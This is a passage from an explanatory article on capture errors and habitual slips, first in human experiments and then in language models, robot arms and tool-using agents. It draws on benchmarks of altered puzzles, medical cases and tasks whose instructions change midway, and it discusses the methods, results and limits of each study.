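None of the five experiments showed that longer training reliably made people persist. In the first, responses to the disconnected shock fell by about 74 per cent, while responses to the other shock hardly changed. In the fourth, people trained for three days had pressed the keys about 8,600 times each on average, compared with about 1,900 for those trained for one day, and both groups adjusted equally well.

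De Wit and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The training may have been too short, since one study of everyday behaviour found that people took 66 days on average to form a habit. Or people may have formed habits in the laboratory but kept them under control, because the task was simple and they had little else to think about. The 2009 experiment took place inside a noisy brain scanner, which could have made that control harder. People who trained for longer in the popcorn experiment did report pressing without having to remember to. Similarly, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without producing more habitual slips.

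The test can also make a deliberate action look like a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this can happen if the experimenter fails to make the outcome less attractive. A person may also forget which outcome goes with which signal and press a key in the belief that it still earns a reward, which is a mistake rather than a slip. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found that knowledge of these pairings fell from 93 to 79 per cent over six days of training, and that people who knew less tended to respond more to the outcomes that had lost their value.

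### Habits under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that people do form habits in the laboratory but usually have time to suppress them. They taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and had them practise for 4,000 trials over four days. They then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people showed no sign of a habit, learning the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed after very little practice in a comparison condition.

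The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare each response. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people could only guess. Between about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. With more time, they usually pressed the new one. After minimal practice, people showed no such tendency to press the old key.

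Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses to the same symbol. The old response is ready at time T₁ and the new one at a later time, T₂, when it replaces the old one. The outcome then depends on the moment t at which the person has to move:

- if t is earlier than T₁, the person guesses;
- if t falls between T₁ and T₂, the person makes the old response;
- if t is later than T₂, the person makes the new response.

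Both times vary from trial to trial, so errors gradually become less common as people get more time. After four days of practice, this account fitted the responses of 17 of the 22 people better than an account without a habit, but after minimal practice the account without a habit fitted better for 21 of them. Practice beyond the four days made the old response ready even sooner, so people were more likely to make it.

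Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a capture error, because a better-practised response replaced the intended one after the researchers had checked that people knew the new arrangement. A similar test of an AI agent would need the same check. If the agent can't follow the changed rule even under easy conditions, its later errors are not evidence that a habit took over.

Other groups have since replicated the effect of time pressure, but it depends on the task. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of training. One group then had to swap two responses, and the other had to withhold responses whose outcome had lost its value. When people in the first group had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on about 89 per cent of the unchanged trials but only 64 per cent of the swapped ones, and the gap shrank quickly with more time. People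 in the second group held back when they should have on about 83 per cent of trials, even at the shortest times. Extra time made only a small difference after the researchers allowed for a general reluctance to press.

People in a hurry may find it easier to do nothing than to do something different. That could help explain why the five earlier experiments found so little, since most of their tests required people to stop responding. But Rafei and colleagues had no group with minimal training, so they can't show how much of the difficulty with swapped responses came from practice.

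### How well the evidence supports each condition

Time pressure is the cause of slips with the clearest experimental support, but many everyday slips happen without it. James's diner had several minutes to remember dinner. For the race to explain that slip, distraction would have to delay the intended response much longer than the fractions of a second in these experiments. This seems plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it.

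The support for strong learning is also good, though it depends on the test. Practice made the old response more likely in Hardwick's experiment but made no reliable difference in de Wit's. Outside the laboratory, *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a study in which people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it whatever intentions they reported. This is evidence of habit, but it is evidence of slips only if those people meant to travel some other way.

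Psychologists also disagree about what practice strengthens. Wood and colleagues discuss a professor who heads for the usual entrance to his office building, although he knows it is closed for renovation. They argue that the familiar surroundings trigger the old action directly. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that all action serves a goal, and that the professor is acting on a leftover goal of using the old entrance. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could refute this, because a defender can always propose another hidden goal. They have a point, but both accounts predict the same slip, so the dispute matters less for predicting slips than for explaining them.

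The evidence that similarity matters comes mainly from the collections of slips, where Norman and Reason agree that habits intrude when the current situation has a lot in common with the habitual one. Hardwick and colleagues used identical symbols before and after the change, so they could not test whether a less similar situation would produce fewer errors. A field experiment described by de Wit and colleagues varied the surroundings. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than other people did, even when it was stale, but they did not do so in a meeting room.

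The interruption experiments showed that divided attention makes people lose their place. The claim that it also lets a stronger habit take over rests more on diaries and the models. The evidence on stress is mixed. Reason believed that stress makes errors more likely, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) found no shift towards habit after acute stress.

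Claims about how common each kind of slip is, including Reason's 40 per cent, still rest mainly on anecdote, as do explanations of single accidents such as the bus crash in Wales. The driver told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. This fits a capture error well, but he could have said the same if he had forgotten which bus he was in.

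## Language models on familiar problems with one detail changed

Habit also affects how people solve problems. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water and found that practice with one method made them less likely to use a simpler one later. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a person keeps using a familiar method after the problem has changed and another method is better or is the only one that works. Researchers can test a language model for this effect without knowing what the model intended. Most change one detail of a well-known problem and check whether the model still gives the well-known answer.

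### Luchins's water jars

In one puzzle, three jars, A, B and C, can hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C. After several puzzles with this formula, people are given others that have a shorter solution, A − C.

| Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
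|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

When the target is 20, both the formula and the direct method work, but the formula takes more pouring. The formula fails when the target is 25. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes a common measure of the effect, which is how much more often people choose the indirect method than the direct one.

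Someone who applies the formula to the last puzzle is doing what they meant to do, so Reason would class the error as a mistake, like the family doctor's diagnosis of flu, rather than a slip. It still resembles capture, because a well-practised routine displaces a less practised one.

Luchins's participants formed their habit during the session, whereas a language model already has habits from its training. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested three models with a design close to Luchins's. They used six sums that had to be worked out in full, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, and six with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel out. If the models behaved like Luchins's participants, seeing the first kind beforehand should have made them worse at the second.

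Seeing slow sums first mostly didn't make the models worse at sums with a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved a third of the shortcut sums on their own and two-thirds after seeing the slow ones. When Haq and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models took three steps on sums that people can do in one, which the researchers interpret as a mental set. But the models took three steps whether or not the slow sums came first, so the request for steps is a likelier cause. Each condition also had only six sums, so one sum changes the score by 17 percentage points.

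### How a common answer can outweigh a stated detail

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A famous puzzle with one word changed is still very similar to the original, so training favours the familiar answer. The changed word makes that answer less probable, but may not lower its probability enough to stop the model from giving it.

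Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the general wording of the puzzle favours the familiar answer by 50 to 1, and that the changed detail favours the right answer by 20 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

odds of the familiar answer = 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 to 1

probability of the familiar answer = 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1) ≈ 0.71

Here the changed detail cuts the odds of the familiar answer from 50:1 to 2.5:1, but the model still gets the puzzle wrong about 71 per cent of the time. If the harness or the user's settings make it always choose the most likely answer, it gets the puzzle wrong every time.

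| Wording favours the familiar answer by | Detail favours the right answer by | Probability of the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 50 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.20 |

A real model doesn't carry out this sum as a separate step, and nobody can read the two figures off its parameters. But the sum leads to predictions that researchers can check. Errors should be more common the better a model knows the original problem, and less common the more clearly the changed detail points to a different answer.

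It also suggests why written reasoning could help or harm. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long series of steps before answering. The model continues from the steps it has written, so it is more likely to answer correctly after a step that spells out what the changed detail implies, and less likely after a step copied from the familiar solution.

### Rare versions of common tasks

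In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that frequency matters. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this even on tasks with a fixed procedure, where likelihood ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found both effects.

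One task was to decode a message by moving each letter back a set number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

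GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It had not substituted the familiar conversion, which would have given 622.4. Low accuracy on unusual tasks is therefore weak evidence of anything like capture unless the wrong answer is the one the familiar task would produce.

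A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On five pairs of tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one, unlike every earlier model in the comparison. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

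The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for some rare tasks than for their common versions, even when its accuracy was almost perfect on both. Task frequency still mattered, but in many cases o1 could make up for a task's rarity by reasoning more.

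### Famous puzzles with changed conditions

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use familiar solutions on altered problems where they no longer apply. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ones. To produce the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 220 competition problems. A second model and a human expert then kept only the versions that were valid and solvable and had a different answer from the original. The changes to the puzzles usually made them trivial. For example, one version of a famous problem about breeding rabbits made the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changed.

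The researchers asked each question 16 times. Several of the models could answer either directly or after extended reasoning, so the comparison on the puzzles holds most other things equal:

| Model | Correct without extended reasoning | Correct with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

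Poor reading does not explain most of these failures. A separate model judged whether the early part of each response reflected the changed condition, and for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning it did so 96 per cent of the time. The model registered the condition and then abandoned it. Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happened:

- In interpretation overload, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts between them.
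- In input distrust, it treats the condition as a typing or translation error. One response dismissed the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs.
- In partial instruction attention, it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

The researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems to see when the familiar solution appeared. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning continued. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network drifted similarly before its errors became visible, but in its hidden values rather than in written text.

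Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why Qwen3-32B did worse on the altered mathematics problems. It solved 73 per cent of the original problems from the AIME, an American school competition, which it may have seen in training, but only 30 per cent of the altered ones. When Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens, its score on the originals fell to 29 per cent, but its score on the altered problems rose to 51 per cent. If the altered problems were only harder, less reasoning should have lowered both scores.

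Input distrust is sometimes reasonable, since people do mistype famous puzzles. Jang and colleagues therefore added a note that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow the instructions. Three versions of this note raised the score on the altered AIME problems from 30 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, so most of the difficulty remained.

### Riddles with the trick removed

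If familiarity causes these errors, models should do worst on altered versions of the most familiar problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 pairs of riddles, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

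| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Ninety-one per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People tended to make the opposite error, taking the original riddles too literally.

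To measure familiarity, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 43 per cent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 per cent lower. Few studies of language models come this close to measuring the strength of a habit separately from the errors it is supposed to cause.

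A model could know a riddle well and still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, so something other than memory must explain why Gemini lost only seven points on the altered versions while Claude lost 69.

The test also gave the models little chance to catch mistakes, because they had to answer without extended reasoning and explain themselves in one sentence. Some of the altered questions are also strange, and anyone who asks what you call a fly with wings is probably joking. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically sensible, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question contained one. Their reply is a fair description of what the models did, but the strangeness of the questions matters more for the remedy. A model that has made a reasonable guess about the user's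 meaning may need only a clearer sign that the unusual wording is deliberate.

### Medical cases that contradict a familiar cue

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar medical rule that nearly always holds leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient taking blood thinners has become less alert, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain and calls for a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right choice is to ask for more information. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and 53 of them include an option to seek more information.

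Five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The best models scored between 48 and 52 per cent, and most of the others scored lower. In a question about an unreliable blood-pressure reading, o1 followed the usual advice to measure again, but chose to do so on the forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this. Kim and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident, in that they often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

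Results improved within about a year. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (2026), Shidara, Prem and colleagues, a team that included most of the original researchers, gave the same questions to newer reasoning models set to their highest level of effort. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75 per cent, compared with the physicians' 66. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning were also statistically indistinguishable from the physicians'. GPT-5.1 avoided the forehead error and based its decision on the patient's condition instead.

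This is strong evidence against the idea that training on text leaves language models permanently unable to override a familiar medical pattern. The questions, scoring and human comparison were the same as in the earlier study, where the researchers had themselves argued that inflexible reasoning limited the models. But the comparison with physicians is imprecise, because only five took part and physicians' true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 55 and 75 per cent. Newer models may also have seen the questions in training, because Kim and colleagues had put them online.

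Shidara and colleagues also suggest that the best models may be less prone to the effect than people. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had got wrong, the top five models reliably answered 55 to 70 per cent correctly, while the physicians had averaged 36 per cent. This comparison favours the models because it uses only questions that these physicians did badly on. A different group of physicians would probably have scored above 36 per cent on them too. A fairer test would choose the questions by their content or by the results of a separate group.

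mARC has another limitation, which is that it contains no unaltered versions of its questions. A wrong answer could come from fixation or from a general weakness in medicine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, dealt with this by writing 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a patient with one disease. The second keeps most of the description but replaces the decisive evidence, so that the correct diagnosis becomes a competing disease. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is:

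pairs in which the model gives the first diagnosis to both cases ÷ pairs in which it diagnoses the first case correctly

| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models learn stronger expectations and so become worse at noticing evidence against them. Their results give this limited support. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had high trap rates, but a smaller medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B, had a higher one, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between model size and robustness.

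A trap rate of about half is also hard to interpret. A model that narrowed each case down to the correct two diseases and then guessed at random would repeat the first diagnosis in half of the pairs whose first case it got right, without having any habit. Such guessing is plausible because Chen and colleagues deliberately started from cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable. Trap rates were highest for diseases such as pulmonary embolism, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions, and this fits Chen and colleagues' explanation better than it fits random guessing. Still, a model may get the second case wrong because it doesn't know the second disease well enough. Hardwick's experiment on key presses avoided this problem by checking first that people knew the new rule.

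In more than 35 per cent of the cases where GPT-5 fell into these traps, it ignored the decisive symptoms altogether. In others it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. Qwen3-32B rarely overlooked the changed condition in the puzzles, perhaps because a short puzzle has fewer other details. A reminder of the detail might help a model that has overlooked it, but is unlikely to help one that has already treated it as an error.

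### Whether the effect is shrinking

Newer models show a much smaller effect than older ones on tests that compare them. The best mARC score rose from 52 to 75 per cent in about a year. Tang (2026) found a similar improvement in *BrainBench* on 100 everyday questions whose obvious answer is wrong. One question is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. GPT-4o answered 39.7 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 70.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning 80.3 per cent.

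The newest models in these tests date from early 2026. Developers have released stronger ones since, so the scores probably overstate how often the best models of late 2026 make such errors. The scores are more useful for predicting which items are likely to stay hard.

One such kind is a question that omits the decisive fact. The rental question includes the short distance, which usually means that walking makes sense, but not the fact that the car has to be at the agency. Tang's eight models averaged 40 per cent accuracy on questions with a hidden physical requirement. GPT-4o and its smaller version scored zero on them, so the other six averaged about 53 per cent. Questions about what someone could see from a particular position were just as hard on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got only 40 per cent of those right.

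These figures are based on five questions per category. Tang designed the questions to be easy for people but did not formally test people on them. Three of the 100 questions never received a correct answer from any model, and it is unclear whether the models share a weakness or the questions have a flaw.

Extended reasoning does not reliably prevent these errors. It raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on Tang's questions by only about three points overall. GPT-5.4 improved on questions about social intentions but did worse on some about simple physics, where Tang thinks it started with a correct answer and reasoned its way to a wrong one. Jang and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale in 2025. The strong results on mARC came from newer models answering questions that stated the contradicting fact outright, so each step of reasoning could use it. A model that has to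 supply that fact itself can reason at length without ever mentioning it.

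## Familiar action sequences in software agents and robots

A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered puzzle makes one wrong choice, but robots and software agents make many choices in a row, and each action changes the situation they face next. A familiar sequence can therefore take over partway through a task, as in Norman's example of the trip to the fish shop. The clearest evidence comes from robots, because researchers can change the instruction at a chosen moment and watch where the arm goes.

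### Robots whose instructions change mid-task

*DERAIL* (2026) tests five models that control robot arms. Each takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In one set of simulated tests, the arm faces ten possible tasks in the same scene, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or turning on a stove. It starts on one task, and after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps the researchers give it the instruction for another. At that moment they also discard any movements the model has already planned and clear its record of earlier steps. The table shows how often each model then completed the new task, over all 90 pairings of an old task with a new one:

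| Robot model | Change at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

The models could do the tasks. π0.5 reportedly succeeds 98 per cent of the time on the same ten tasks when the instruction stays fixed.

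Lingering influence from the old instruction is an unlikely explanation, because π0.5 also usually failed in a second set of tests that had no earlier instruction. The researchers placed the arm partway along the path to a coloured block or a button, then gave the model only the instruction for a different target. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3 per cent of episodes that began early on the path, 5.8 per cent of those that began in the middle and 0.8 per cent of those that began near the end.

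*DERAIL* traces the problem to the demonstrations the models learned from. In them, a gripper close to a bowl almost always picks it up, so the models saw few examples of turning away. This resembles Norman's account of capture, with the gripper's position as the point where the familiar and intended actions diverge.

The researchers also tried to teach OpenVLA-OFT to stop. They trained it further on 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move, mixed with 50 ordinary demonstrations. They then interrupted ten tasks with that instruction, at five moments each. In all 50 runs, the arm ended up more than 10 centimetres from its position at the interruption, and the average distance after 100 further steps was 23 centimetres. The result would be more convincing with a check that the arm stayed still when it received this instruction at the start of a task.

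The researchers also looked for the cue that keeps the action going. When they switched the instruction to "remain still" as the arm approached a bowl, the arm lifted the bowl in 20 out of 20 runs. It still lifted the bowl in 17 runs when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. It never lifted the bowl when they froze the cameras on the opening images, which kept the model from seeing the gripper get closer. The sight of the gripper near the bowl therefore seems to act like one of Norman's trigger conditions.

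Complete capture, in which the robot finishes the wrong task, made up only 1 to 18 per cent of failures in the tests with blocks and a button, depending on the model. For π0, the share rose from zero after the earliest changes to 31 per cent after the latest. *DERAIL* reasonably counts partial drift towards another task as the same kind of failure, but some of these robots may just have been bad at reaching the new target from an unfamiliar position. Any task whose usual path passes nearby can pull the arm off course, not only the one the robot was doing.

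### Where the new instruction loses its influence

π0.5 has a language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action part, which turns the result into movements. To find out where the new instruction lost its influence, the researchers compared two moments on the way to a wine bottle. At each moment they kept the image the same, gave the model four different instructions in turn, and measured how far apart its internal values were.

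Near the bottle, the four instructions kept 95 per cent of their earlier separation in the language part of the model. In the action part, they kept only 16 per cent when the model began to compute a movement and 19 per cent when it finished. The model still represented the tasks differently, but the difference hardly affected the arm.

This fits Norman's fish-shop driver better than Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network. It is also the most direct evidence so far that an instruction can persist inside a learned model while a habit controls the action. However, the detailed comparison comes from one path of one robot model, though a second path shows the same general pattern. An instruction may also leave a distinct trace in the language part without being an intention.

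### Steering the robot away from the habit

Near the bottle or the bowl, the new instruction often still changes the proposed movement slightly. *DERAIL* amplifies that change. At each decision, the method asks the model what it would do under the new instruction, and what it would do from the same position under the instruction for a rival task. Both answers contain the pull of the habit, so subtracting one from the other mostly leaves the effect of the instruction. The method adds some of this difference to the movement:

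a_final = a_new + λ Σₕ (a_new − aₕ) / dₕ

Here a_new is the movement proposed under the new instruction, and aₕ is the movement proposed under the instruction for rival task h. dₕ is the gripper's distance from the demonstrated paths for that task, and λ sets the overall strength. The sum includes only rivals whose paths pass close to the gripper and weights the closest ones most heavily.

Suppose the arm is near a red block and the instruction is now to pick up a blue one to its right. In this example, which uses made-up movements, the model outputs 1 centimetre right and 3 forward for the blue block, and 0 right and 4 forward for the red one. The difference is 1 right and 1 back. With λ at 0.03, as in the main experiments, and a distance of 0.05, the weight is 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6. Adding 0.6 times the difference to the blue-block movement gives 1.6 right and 2.4 forward, which turns the arm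 more sharply towards the blue block.

In the tests that began partway along another task's path, this correction raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent. On a real arm with red and blue blocks, it raised π0's successes from 22 to 52 in 80 trials. Making the original movement larger lowered success, so the direction of the correction matters. The size of the gain shows that in many of the failures the model's own proposals already contained the information needed to succeed, so those failures were not due to inability.

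The method has less to amplify when the two proposals are nearly identical. From the latest starting positions, π0.5's success rate rose only from 0.8 to 14.2 per cent. The full version also needs a list of possible rival tasks and demonstrations of each. A simpler version that is given only the previous instruction raised π0's success rate from 6.7 to 35.4 per cent, while the full version raised it to 45.4 per cent.

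Practice at turning away from a habitual action can also weaken the habit. In tests without steering that started from early positions, training π0.5 on successful steered runs raised its success rate from 23.3 to 57.1 per cent. Training on the same number of successful unsteered runs raised it only to 32.5 per cent.

### Search agents that keep to their old tools

Software agents choose between tools rather than movements, and training can also make them favour some tools over others. The developers of Tongyi DeepResearch trained the agent to answer questions with a fixed set of five tools, including web search. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) added three tools for working with images and gave the agent 100 questions that called for visual search.

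| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Describe an image (new) | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| Locate objects in an image (new) | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Search with part of an image (new) | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

Tongyi made about 8 per cent of its calls to the new tools, compared with 38 per cent for Qwen3 and 26 per cent for Gemini. Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia. The comparison with Qwen3 is more useful because Qwen3 is a general-purpose model of the same size and family as Tongyi. Still, the two differ in more than their experience with a fixed set of tools. Tongyi also used the image-description tool about as often as Gemini did.

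In one failed run, the agent used the new tools to find a character in a green hood and search for that part of the image. It then dismissed the results as generic, returned to its routine of broad text searches and gave a wrong answer. Habit may have caused this return, or the agent may have misjudged which results were worth pursuing, which would make the error a mistake rather than a slip.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a single decision could rescue a failed run. A stronger model picked a decision in the run and proposed an alternative, and Tongyi continued from there. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's suggestions, Tongyi succeeded on 23 per cent of previously failed visual questions, compared with 11 per cent when it continued from the original decision. But success also rose from 4 to 9 per cent on previously failed text questions, which don't depend on the image tools. Some of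 the benefit may therefore come from good advice in general rather than from breaking a habit.

Giving Tongyi the new tools did not fully solve the problem. It answered 16.6 per cent of a larger set of visual questions with them, and 21.6 per cent after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It reached 28.8 per cent when Liu and colleagues first trained it on alternative decisions that had rescued failed runs and then applied reinforcement learning.

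### A habit built on purpose

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) measured how predictable an agent's tool use is, using 6,014 tool calls recorded in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In 88.7 per cent of cases, the agent's next action after moving to a new place was to look around. The uncertainty about the next call was 3.50 bits when the previous calls were unknown, which is equivalent to about 11 equally likely options. Knowing the last two calls reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four options.

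This predictability is not in itself evidence of habit, because the order of the calls partly reflects what the task requires. An agent that enters an unknown room has good reason to look around, and would do so even if it worked out every step from scratch.

Jia and Li used it to save computation. Their program, AutoTool, keeps a record of which tools have followed which, and before each step it scores the likely candidates:

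score = (1 − α) × frequency score + α × context score

The frequency score reflects how often the tool has followed the latest calls, and the context score reflects how well its description matches the agent's recent reasoning. With α at 0.5, the two count equally. If the best score passes a threshold and the program can fill in the details of the call, it runs the tool without querying the language model. The formula is similar to the sum of activation and match in the fish-shop example, but its purpose is to save money.

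In ScienceWorld, AutoTool cut the average number of model calls per task from 23.3 to 17.8, while the agent's progress score hardly changed, at 0.708 compared with 0.716. To limit the risk, Jia and Li let the program choose at most 30 per cent of actions, and never two in a row.

The program's recorded failures show what a habit does when nothing checks it against the situation. They come from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks:

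- The goal was to put two CDs in a safe. The agent was holding a CD at a desk, and the program tried to put it in a drawer.
- The agent had just picked up a bar of soap from a countertop, and the program sent it to the countertop where it already was.
- The agent arrived at a sink, and the program tried to open it, because going to a container often comes before opening it.

In each case, the action belongs to a common routine but a detail of the situation makes it wrong or pointless. But the program made these errors without using the language model, so they are not evidence that a model would make them. They are more useful as examples of pure habit to compare with a model's own failures.

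The details of each tool call were harder to automate than the order of the tools. In ALFWorld, only 22 to 30 per cent of the program's attempts to fill in these details led to a successful call. The figure was 67 to 77 per cent in an academic database, where one tool's output often supplies the next tool's input.

### Habits formed within one session

The robots and Tongyi learned their habits in training. An agent can also develop a habit during a run, from the record of its own earlier actions.

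Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, isolated this effect with a game in which a model repeatedly chooses between ten coloured buttons, each with a different average reward. The researchers wrote the history of earlier choices themselves, repeating one button up to 100 times regardless of its reward. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters then chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time. The version with 27 billion parameters did so only 14 per cent of the time, and its choice became less certain as the repetitions increased.

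The larger model had a different weakness. It settled early on whichever button had given the highest reward so far and rarely tried the others. Over 50 turns of the ordinary game, it tried only about 65 per cent of the ten buttons. The repeated presses can look like a habit in a log, but the agent chooses the button because of its past rewards, not because it has pressed it often.

In the same study, the larger model often failed to act on its own reasoning. Its written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in 64 per cent of those cases it still pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far. It pressed the truly best button in only about a quarter of them. The model departed from sound reasoning, but this is not a clear case of capture, because it again favoured the action with the best record, not the most frequent one. In a 2026 version of the paper, Schmied and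 colleagues report that the biases persist in two other families of models. All the models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and the two sizes differed sharply, so the strongest agents may not copy their own history in the same way.

An engineer who finds an agent repeating itself needs to know which kind of habit is responsible:

| | Habit from training | Habit formed in one session |
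|---|---|---|
| What sustains it | The model's parameters | Earlier actions in the context window |
| If the engineer clears the history | It remains | It disappears |
| Example | The arm grasps the bowl it is near | A small model repeats the most frequent button |

The simplest test is to keep the current state of the task, remove the record of earlier actions and let the model choose again. The robot tests that began partway along a path did much the same, and the failures remained. The distinction is not absolute, because a model's tendency to copy its history must also come from training. Schmied and colleagues suspect this tendency is a by-product of learning to continue text.

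### Failures from leaving the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found that failed agent runs strayed from the usual routine, whereas they should follow it too closely if habits were the main cause of failure. Lee analysed runs from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

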